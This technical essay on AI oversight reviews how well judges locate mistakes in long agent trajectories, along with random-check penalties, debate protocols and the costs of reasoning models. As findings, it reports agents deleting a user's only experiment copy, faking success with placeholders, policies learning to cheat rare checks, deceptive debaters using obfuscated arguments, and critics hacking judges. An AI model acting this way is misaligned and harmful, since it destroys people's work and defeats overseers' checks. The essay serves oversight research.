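In most of the 2026 benchmarks, which use agents that act in software environments, longer trajectories are harder to check. The most detailed benchmark, from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), contains 1,423 real runs of up to 200 steps. Annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Six leading models then tried to find that mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) and *LongRCA Bench* (2026) set similar tasks but define the decisive mistake slightly differently.

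| Benchmark | Trajectories | How often models found the decisive mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Biological data analysis, 10 steps on average | 63.2% (best model) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software engineering, 28 steps on average | 26.8% (best model) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Computer use, 33 steps on average | 32.3% (best model) |
| *AgentProcessBench* | Longest quarter | 11 to 22 points below the usual rate |
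| *TRAJDEBUG* | Short | 35–50% (existing methods) |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Long | Below 15% (existing methods), over 20% (new method) |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Mistake a median of 48 steps before the end | 13.2% (best existing method) |

The short runs in Rahman and colleagues' comparison are all biology, so the effect of length is mixed up with that of subject. They state that the effect holds within each subject, but their preprint has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), using a small model, found no steady relationship between length and accuracy on one of its datasets, although very long cases in another were particularly hard. In *AgentProcessBench*, one Gemini model lost much of its accuracy on long trajectories when it answered directly but stayed fairly stable when it reasoned first. Judges that think for longer may therefore avoid some of the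 decline, but the extra thinking raises c.

The models often named a step close to the right one. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of failed software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. That is accurate enough to show a person where to look, but not to assign a reward to each step.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to tell whether a run failed than where it failed. They score judges by F1, which combines the share of failed runs that a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The best judges scored 69.9% on software engineering and 88.2% on computer use. But 306 of the 600 software runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run without reading the trajectory would score about 68%. On computer use, where three quarters of the runs had failed, it would score about 86%. The best judges therefore barely beat this rule on the longer tasks.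 They beat it by a large margin only on the short biology runs (80.0% against about 54%).

The same figures give a rough estimate of e. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs but also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. If those false alarms were spread evenly over 28 independent steps, it would wrongly reject nearly 3% of sound steps. For Claude Opus 4.6 the rate is about 0.7%, but it missed two thirds of the failed runs. Even at 0.7%, only about one in 1,000 sound trajectories of 1,000 steps would pass every check. The estimate is crude because the models judged whole runs, not individual steps, but it suggests that the 0.1% in the earlier calculation is optimistic.

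Training a checker for this job looks more promising than using a larger general model. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,904 labelled trajectories and report that it finds first mistakes more accurately than much larger judges. Scout reads the run once and labels every step, so it uses little compute. When Scout picked the best of several attempts by an agent, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro picked. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

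Scout's training also ran into the aggregation problem. A reward for labelling every step correctly was nearly always zero. Averaging the accuracy on sound steps and the accuracy on flawed steps gave half credit to a checker that called every step sound. Scout's reward instead multiplied the two accuracies, so that calling every step sound or every step flawed scored zero, and added a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole run. This method grades a checker against known labels, so a developer can't apply it directly to a policy, whose steps have no such labels.

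### Checking less than the whole trajectory

Since full checks are expensive and unreliable, a developer may prefer to judge only the final output. Unlike step checks, this doesn't penalise mistakes that the agent later repairs. In the software runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, agents solved 72% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake, mainly because failing tests alerted them. A rule that every step must pass would reject all of those successes. In computer use, where agents lack such feedback, they solved 19% of the tasks in which they had made a mistake.

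Checking only the final output can't reveal harm done along the way. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. A safety audit of the trajectories found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and three quarters of them irreversible. It also found agents faking success with placeholder results, most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check. An overseer that reads only the final plan for the depots would also miss harm done before that plan was finished.

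Checking summaries of the work takes less effort than checking every step. With one summary for every 20 steps, the overseer would read 50 summaries instead of 1,000 steps. The evidence favours using the summaries as an index to the records. The method proposed in *LongRCA Bench* uses summaries and an outline to choose which parts of the trajectory to examine, then works from the original records. It found the root mistake in 24.1% of runs, nearly twice the rate of the best existing method with the same model. An overseer that never returns to the records will miss any mistake the summaries don't show. For example, "freed disk space to continue the build" could accurately summarise deleting somebody's experiment. A policy that writes its own summaries and earns reward when they look good may also learn to leave things out.

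The overseer could instead check a sample of steps, or follow a single branch of the tree. If it checks 50 steps at random out of 1,000, it has a 5% chance of including the one that contains the only mistake. But mistakes often come in clusters, which improves the odds. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If a run contains 30 wrong steps, a random 50 will include at least one of them almost 80% of the time. That may be enough to mark the run as bad, but the wrong step it catches will often be a consequence of the original mistake. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up gradually.

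An overseer can oversample high-stakes steps, such as those that delete files or spend money, only if it can recognise them without reading everything. When Rahman and colleagues compared a simple pattern search with their full audit, the search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

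## Can checking one branch of the tree stand in for checking all of it?

Checking a few random steps of a long trajectory takes little compute, but it usually misses an isolated mistake. Checking a few random leaves of a decomposition tree has the same problem. One way to compensate is to penalize a failed check so heavily that cheating lowers the model's expected reward even when checks are rare.

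Suppose the bus agent's plan rests on a tree with 1,024 leaves, which the overseer gets by splitting the main question in two, splitting each half in two, and so on ten times. The plan is sound only if every leaf is true. One leaf is false, and if nobody notices, the policy gains 1 unit of reward from it. The overseer checks a single leaf at random, so it finds the false one with probability 1/1,024. If a failed check costs the policy a penalty P, the cheat earns on average

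1,023/1,024 − P/1,024

which is below zero only if P exceeds 1,023. With ten random leaves the penalty has to exceed about 101, and with 100 leaves about 9. If the overseer also evaluates only 1% of whole outputs, the penalty for a single-leaf check rises to more than 102,000.

### A penalty that the learner almost never sees

William Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* builds a training method on this arithmetic. The supervisor needs some chance, however small, of detecting a forbidden action, and sets the penalty in inverse proportion to that chance. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a less certain punishment has to be more severe.

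Saunders's main example is an agent that has to write an original critical analysis using a library. The supervisor can read only a small part of the library, so it can't tell whether the agent copied from a book. Saunders has the supervisor compare the analysis with a randomly drawn set of books. If the agent plagiarised, at least one possible set contains its sources. The supervisor will almost never draw that set, but the penalty for being caught is large enough that an agent that knows it has plagiarised expects to lose.

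Saunders assumes that the agent has a correct model of this reward, but a reinforcement learning policy mostly learns about its reward by trying things. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, a policy that cheats every time has an even chance of getting through about 710 attempts without a penalty, and training reinforces the cheat after each of them. The rewards also become very noisy, with a standard deviation about 32 times what the cheat is worth. A language model could read a description of the penalty in its prompt, but training would still adjust its weights according to the rewards it received, which would favour the cheat for hundreds of attempts.

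A penalty this large also makes the checker's mistakes more harmful. If the checker wrongly rejects 0.1% of true leaves, an honest plan worth 1 unit incurs the penalty of 1,023 once in 1,000 times, so its average reward is slightly below zero. Cheating would still be worse, but the policy would do best by refusing to write a plan.

Saunders points out a further problem with agents that aren't sure whether they are breaking the rule. An agent whose essay on Shakespeare might accidentally echo several books would rather analyse an obscure blog post, even if the Shakespeare essay is more valuable. It would also prefer actions whose faults, if any, are hard to detect. Basing the penalty for each action on the exact chance of detecting a violation would remove both distortions, but usually nobody knows that chance. Using a low estimate still deters known violations but only partly removes the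 excessive caution.

### What one random leaf can measure

Random checking works much better when the overseer wants an average. Give each of n leaves a score between 0 and 1, and let the reward be the score of one leaf drawn at random. The expected reward is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

which is exactly the average over the whole tree. A bus report with 36 supported claims out of 40 gets a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.90, the same as if the overseer had checked every claim. The single check is noisier, but over many reports the policy trains on the same average signal for a fortieth of the checks.

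The average leaf score is different from soundness, which requires *every* leaf to be true. A tree with 1,024 true leaves has an average score of 1, and the same tree with one false leaf has an average of about 0.999, but only the first plan is sound. No reward based on one random leaf can estimate soundness without bias, because its expected value changes by the same amount with each additional false leaf, whereas soundness drops from 1 to 0 at the first false leaf and stays there.

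Saunders's penalty has the same problem. With F false leaves and a penalty of 1,023, the expected reward is 1 − F, which is correct for zero or one false leaf but keeps falling as F increases. That is good enough as an incentive, because a policy that had learned how the penalty works would prefer a sound plan. But a passed check gives almost no information about whether a particular plan is sound, so the method is of little use for an audit.

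### Letting an opponent choose the branch

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having an adversary, rather than chance, choose which branch to check. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Both models train on the verdict in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is the other's loss.

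In a debate over a tree, one debater defends the plan and splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent picks the subclaim it disputes. The defender then splits that subclaim, and the two repeat these steps until they reach a leaf that a person can judge. A binary tree with 1,024 leaves takes 10 descents and one judgement, and one with a million leaves takes 20 descents.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. A coder model writes a large change to a codebase and a reviewer model checks it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs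 a different version from the one documented. A person can quickly look up which version is running without having read the rest of the code.

An opponent could also have helped with the charging plan in which step 700 overloaded the grid connection described at step 40. An opponent that spots the conflict can cite the two steps and leave the judge a single comparison, instead of one for every pair of steps. (It has to read the whole trajectory to do so, which means that debate saves the judge's effort and not the opponent's.)

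Irving and colleagues described the gain using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can handle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a proof short enough to check. If both debaters play optimally, the same judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and that most theorists believe is much larger. In a first experiment, two agents competed to convince a classifier that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

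The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent never picks the wrong branch, but real opponents sometimes will. The table is for the tree with one false leaf among 1,024 and assumes the opponent's errors at each split are independent.

| Chance that the opponent picks the right half at each split | Chance of reaching the false leaf | Penalty needed to deter the cheat |
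|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 34 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,023 |

An opponent that is right 90% of the time makes cheating easy to deter, but one that can only guess is no better than checking at random.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They wanted attentive judges who couldn't solve the problems alone, so they hired people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question.

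Dishonest debaters found several tactics, and the researchers changed the rules to counter each one. Some debaters evaded questions, so the researchers required a fixed format for claims and objections. Others made true claims that were misleading as a whole, which is also a weakness of claim-level rewards. The researchers added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything claimed so far, which let the honest debater attack the misleading implication. To stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. When the debaters were people, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate acted as the copy.

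One tactic still worked after all of this. A dishonest debater could often make an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published its factors, though a quick test proves that it has some. To argue that it has none, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again. Much modern encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers, so the honest debater can't win by trying harder.

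The researchers don't expect this example to defeat a debate, because an honest debater could probably explain to the judge that checking the quick test is far easier than finding factors. Their physics examples worried them more. In general, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds reasonable, would help prove the false answer, and has about a 50% chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then argues in the same way for the subclaim and for the step from it to the answer.

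Formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that is as likely as not to be true, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false: the implication if A is true, and the first assertion if A is false. When the opponent attacks one of them, the debater splits it again with a new statement B. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible leaves, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which.

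To the judge, a dishonest argument in which nearly every leaf is correct looks almost the same as an honest argument for a complicated truth, in which every leaf is correct. One debater says the argument probably contains no flaw, and the other says it probably does. In the physics experiments, the honest argument trees had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The two debaters' probabilities at the leaves differed by at most about 100% versus 96%, so a judge often had to be 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater.

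Starting a debate about whether the argument is suspicious may not help the honest debater. The debater may have good grounds for suspicion, but they are often like an experienced physicist's sense that approaching a problem a certain way makes things messy. That sense comes from having solved many problems, and it is hard to break down into steps that a layperson can check.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checking would have found its flaws. This requires the argument to be either small compared with the computation available in training, or robust, meaning that it stays correct unless it has many flaws. For example, if a plan fails only when at least a quarter of its leaves are false, one random check catches a bad plan at least a quarter of the time, so a penalty just above 3 is enough. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important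 decisions have no argument of either kind. They suspect that iterated amplification has the same limit. There, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer, and such a tree can look just like a correct one until someone expands all of it.

### Writing the whole argument out

One theoretical response, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), gives up recursion. It aims for an honest debater to need little more computation than solving the problem takes, and for the number of human judgements to stay fixed however long the argument is. The defender writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent reads all of it and picks one step for the person to judge.

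This defeats obfuscation because a debater has to state the hard part. A debater who claimed that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write out why each candidate fails, and there are far too many candidates. The debater on the correct side gets a higher average reward even if its computing time is limited.

The drawback is that the argument has to be long. In the code-review example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the change works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, the person makes one judgement instead of 1,024, but one model has to write every leaf and another has to read them all, so the developer needs roughly as much compute as for the full tree. A model may also have learned to recognise immediately something that would take millions of steps to justify to a layperson, in which case nobody can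 write the argument out. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether a single model can convince the judge about as efficiently without an opponent.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but change what the opponent has to do. In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent no longer looks for the flaw. It only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. They call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob, and a debate goes as follows:

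1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims and states whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the original claim. If they have moved from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If they have moved the other way, she loses.
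5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from there. The stakes rise in each round, and in the last one a human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

The debate still follows a single path, but Alice chooses it, and she does best by choosing the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong.

An obfuscated argument no longer helps Alice. Suppose that each split hides one false subclaim out of two, and that nobody can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 50% chance of being false and halves that probability at each level Alice descends, so after ten splits he gives each leaf a 1 in 1,024 chance. If Alice bets that these probabilities are too high, she gains a tiny amount on each of the 1,023 true leaves and loses heavily on the false one, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore give probabilities that Alice can't show to be wrong without knowing where the flaw is.

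Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game, in terms of the number of rounds d and a number ρ that measures how fragile the argument is:

- *Completeness*: if an honest Alice can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable enough for the chosen ρ, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computation he uses.
- *Soundness*: for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob holds her average payoff to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1), plus an error that shrinks as Bob uses more computation.

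The completeness result still holds if its conditions fail on a small share of questions, and the soundness result needs no such conditions. If Bob plays the strategy in the soundness result, an Alice who is right on 70% of questions earns at most about 70% of what a fully honest Alice can secure. A developer can therefore tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked. The guarantee applies only to averages, so a single debate may still reward the wrong side.

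The soundness proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find him. It constructs him by a procedure that needs the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody could run it. The upper bound on his size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A trained model might be much smaller than the bound, but the theory gives no reason to expect that it will be.

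### True arguments that lose

The number ρ comes from a condition called *stability*. Take a claim and the correct answers to its subclaims, and suppose that each answer is changed with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable at that point if

probability that the verdict on the claim changes ≤ ρ × ε

however the changes are correlated, and a stable argument meets this condition at every point the debate might visit. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others, and its main theorem contained an error as a result. The version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Three of its authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it.

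Arguments that add up a lot of uncertain evidence are stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. Errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Checking one branch isn't enough when every part of an argument has to be right. Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, all true. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He is then wrong by only 10 percentage points on each subclaim, yet his estimates imply that the claim is certainly false. Alice can descend into any of the ten and expose a small error, but she can't recover what she lost on the large one unless the stakes rise by a factor ρ of at least 10 at each level. Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument with one hidden flaw,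 so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both.

A true claim therefore loses if Alice knows only fragile arguments for it, even if she and Bob both know it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of reasoning that depends on every part being exactly right, and suggest that debaters could write those as formal proofs for a computer to check. "All 40 claims in this bus report are true" is fragile in the same way, but "most of the evidence on running costs favours electric buses" is not. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because soundness doesn't require stability.

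Stability also determines how quickly a model can learn from the game. If the debate follows random branches, with ten subclaims per split and five rounds, a developer would have to run about 100,000 debates to see one that exposes the flaw. Under the theorem, the number falls to around 1,000 when ρ is 4, but returns to 100,000 when ρ is set to 10 to accommodate fragile arguments.

### What happens when models train this way

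Most experiments with trained debaters have used much simpler games that don't descend through a tree. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain in a judge's accuracy from training models to debate, after an earlier attempt had found no significant gain. In 2026, two groups used reinforcement learning to train models in a setting closer to oversight, where one model proposes an answer, a critic attacks it and a weaker model judges.

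Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the stronger result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The same policy played the solver and the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The problems had known answers, so the team could measure how often the judge was fooled, but the debaters never trained on those answers.

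| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6 |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7 |
| Automatic check against the known answer | 77.3 |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the automatic check. The change over time probably matters more than the two extra points. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't tell when the peak has passed, so a method that keeps accuracy from declining is very useful. A weaker judge was fooled sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for this.

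In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic's critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also cut off explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers add such limits.

In the forum post *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. The rules rewarded the critic for a rejection whether or not the critic had found a real flaw. Solutions became more accurate than in training without a critic, but after about 50 steps the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic had learned to call every solution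 incomplete or inadequate in emphatic language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver kept improving regardless, though the result comes from a single run.

The critic may not need training if its only purpose is to direct the judge's attention. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-n sampling as a stand-in for training. Extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to fool, but optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists protecting the judge from exploitation as an open problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports earlier work finding that debate succeeds less often as the model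 under oversight gets stronger.

In all of these games the judge sees the whole solution, so they test whether a critic can point to the right place but not whether a debate can follow the right branches down ten levels. Guan and Hou (2026) tried the full descent in *When Debate Fails*. Following the 2025 preprint, they trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages of text. The prover split the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, the estimator assigned them probabilities, the prover chose a branch, and stronger models judged the leaf by majority vote. They updated the estimator after every batch to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch.

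Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative while its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put nearly everything close to 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and they describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. That is hard to accept given the limitations they list. The models were small, the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 steps, and nothing in the training rewarded coherent subclaims. If a prover can't split a question sensibly, the incentives can't take effect. They also kept the trees shallow to save compute and included no arguments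 with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test the protocol on the problem it was designed to solve. They don't regard the result as a refutation of the protocol.

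## What changes when the trained model also thinks for a long time?

Debate and random checks reduce the overseer's work, but the amount needed also depends on the policy. The 2018 proposals assumed a policy that answers quickly and an overseer that works slowly. Since late 2024, leading developers have trained *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer and do better the more they write. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, with a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. The forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that this accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute used for each answer, so each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by about the same amount.

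Suppose a policy spends 1,000 tokens on a bus report and the overseer judges it with a tree of 100 calls, each of 1,000 tokens. The cost ratio k is then 100. If the policy learns to think for 100,000 tokens, k depends on what happens to the tree:

| | Policy's tokens per report | Tree's tokens per check | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick policy, quick calls | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Slow policy, quick calls | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
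| Slow policy, slow calls | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 |

With a slow policy and quick calls, checking every report only doubles the compute needed to produce it, but the overseer no longer does more thinking than the policy. The policy might use its 100,000 tokens to compare eight charging schedules and recommend the cheapest. A call of 1,000 tokens can check the arithmetic in the report, but it can't repeat the comparison. Letting every call read the policy's reasoning would help, but the calls would then read 10 million tokens in total. If reading a token takes an eighth as much compute as writing one, k rises from 1 to about 13.

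The overseer regains its lead when it uses slow calls, and oversight takes the same share of the budget as it did at the start. But each check costs 100 times more, so a developer who could once check 100,000 reports can now check 1,000 for the same money. By the formula of Aouad and colleagues, having fewer checks lowers the limit on the policy's gain by a little over a fifth, provided the checks aren't consistently wrong in the same way.

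The logarithm explains why a fixed tree can't keep its lead. If a system that spends T tokens scores a + b·log₁₀(T), the overseer's lead over the policy is

b · log₁₀(k)

which is 2b when k is 100 and zero when k is 1. The lead depends on the ratio, but the bill depends on the number of tokens. This simple model flatters the tree by treating 100 separate calls as one long train of thought. It also ignores the possibility that judging a report is easier than writing one, which could make an overseer useful even with k at 1.

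### Will falling prices pay the bill?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks fell over three years. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, though Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls were the most recent and may not last. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) instead measured the price of tokens from models in the same market tier, which halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. If a check became 100 times more expensive, the time it would take to fall back to its old price would differ greatly across these rates.

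| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slowest milestone | 9 times | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions | 40 times | 15 months |
| Du, economy models | 1.9 times | 7.3 years |
| Du, mid-tier models | 1.6 times | 10.3 years |

Epoch AI's rates are more relevant to a developer who needs an overseer of fixed ability, because the developer can switch to a newer, smaller model that does the same job. Newer models may also need fewer tokens. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about Epoch AI's data, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems, and GPT-5.2 got the same score in December with 5 million.

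But the ability that an overseer needs isn't fixed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with costlier models. If the overseer has to be as capable as the newest policy, its tokens cost as much as the policy's, and falling prices lower both costs equally without changing their ratio. Falling prices do make it cheap to check the kind of work that models did a year or two ago.

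### Thinking longer or splitting up

A policy's long reasoning is *serial*, since each token can draw on everything before it. A tree's calls are mostly *parallel*, with separate copies working at the same time and a later call combining their results. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. A hundred calls of 1,000 tokens take 10 seconds if they all run at once, so a tree of quick calls adds little delay. If every call uses 100,000 tokens, each level of the tree adds about 17 minutes.

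Some tasks have to be done serially. Checking 40 sources is easy to divide into parallel parts, but improving a charging schedule by repeated adjustment isn't, because each adjustment starts from the last. A reasoning model can also ask itself subquestions and combine the answers within one chain of thought. The trained model therefore already does part of what amplification was supposed to add, and an external decomposition tree mainly adds separate contexts.

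Separate contexts don't seem worth using for question answering. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single models with teams of model calls, given the same number of thinking tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0%, a team that planned the steps and worked through them in order averaged 37.6%, and a team that solved subtasks in parallel averaged 34.2%. The single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except 100 tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason.

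Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. If C is the full context, M the messages that team members pass on, and Y the correct answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from the context can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. That is true, but the theorem compares the best possible readers of C and M and puts no limit on how long they think. Decomposition was never supposed to add information. It was supposed to help a limited reader use the information it has. Tran and Kiela allow for this, and predict that teams will catch up when a single model uses its context badly, for example because the context is long or noisy.

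### Does a reasoning judge still benefit from a tree?

Judging differs from answering because a judge often has to find one flaw in a long text. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful comparison at equal compute. Its method checks a proof several times and rejects it as soon as any check finds an error. The most effective version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, with a prompt that tells the model to concentrate on that part. These three rounds take at most seven checks, and fewer if an early check finds an error.

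On 1,000 olympiad solutions that people had graded, a single check by GPT-5-mini passed 92% of the correct proofs and caught about 66% of the flawed ones. Three rounds of progressively finer checks passed 85% and caught 82%. This gained more accuracy per token than letting one check think for longer, even after Huang and colleagues counted the tokens used to reread the proof. Grading errors explain some of the apparent loss on correct proofs. Huang and colleagues examined 20 supposedly correct proofs that the method had rejected with GPT-5-mini, and 10 contained critical errors that the human graders had missed. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense. The method still improved weaker models' overall scores, often by more than it improved stronger models' scores, but it also made the weaker models reject more correct proofs.

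Majority voting barely helped. If each check has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle flaw and the checks are independent, a majority of three detects it only 22% of the time, because when any check detects the flaw, usually only one does. At least one of the three detects it 66% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro Preview solve the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, revising its proofs until they passed a check:

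| Method | Points out of 42 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checks | 13 | 129,000 |
| Up to 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressively finer checks | 22 | 985,000 |

Finer checks gave a higher score with fewer tokens, but four of the five extra points came from one problem. A smaller programming experiment had a similar result, though the difference in score was only one task in a single run. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a model working with a reviewer solved 14 of 15 hard tasks using an average of 2,643 tokens, while a model that only reasoned for longer solved 13 using 4,137.

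Splitting suits proofs because one bad step ruins the whole, but even in mathematics, finer splitting isn't always better. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that checking every few steps tended to become more competitive with checking every step as the compute budget grew. With a small budget, checking at all may be a poor use of tokens. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that generating more solutions and taking the most common answer worked better at small budgets, and that reasoning checkers did better only at higher ones.

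The evidence on rubrics is weaker than it looks. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges were more accurate when they checked one criterion per call than when they checked a whole list, and that explicit reasoning also helped. But its test was built from criteria on which four judges had disagreed when reading the whole list, which probably favours separate calls. Reasoning models did well on the harder cases, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8%, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, scored 56.0%. However, o3 was one of the two models whose agreement determined the correct labels for those cases.

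More calls also help less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two classifiers that return probabilities and write no reasoning. On criteria with graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters. When one of the classifiers, Jev, was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, against about 50% if their errors had been independent. The main findings did not change when the language models judged whole rubrics instead of one criterion at a time, or with higher reasoning effort or more expensive models.

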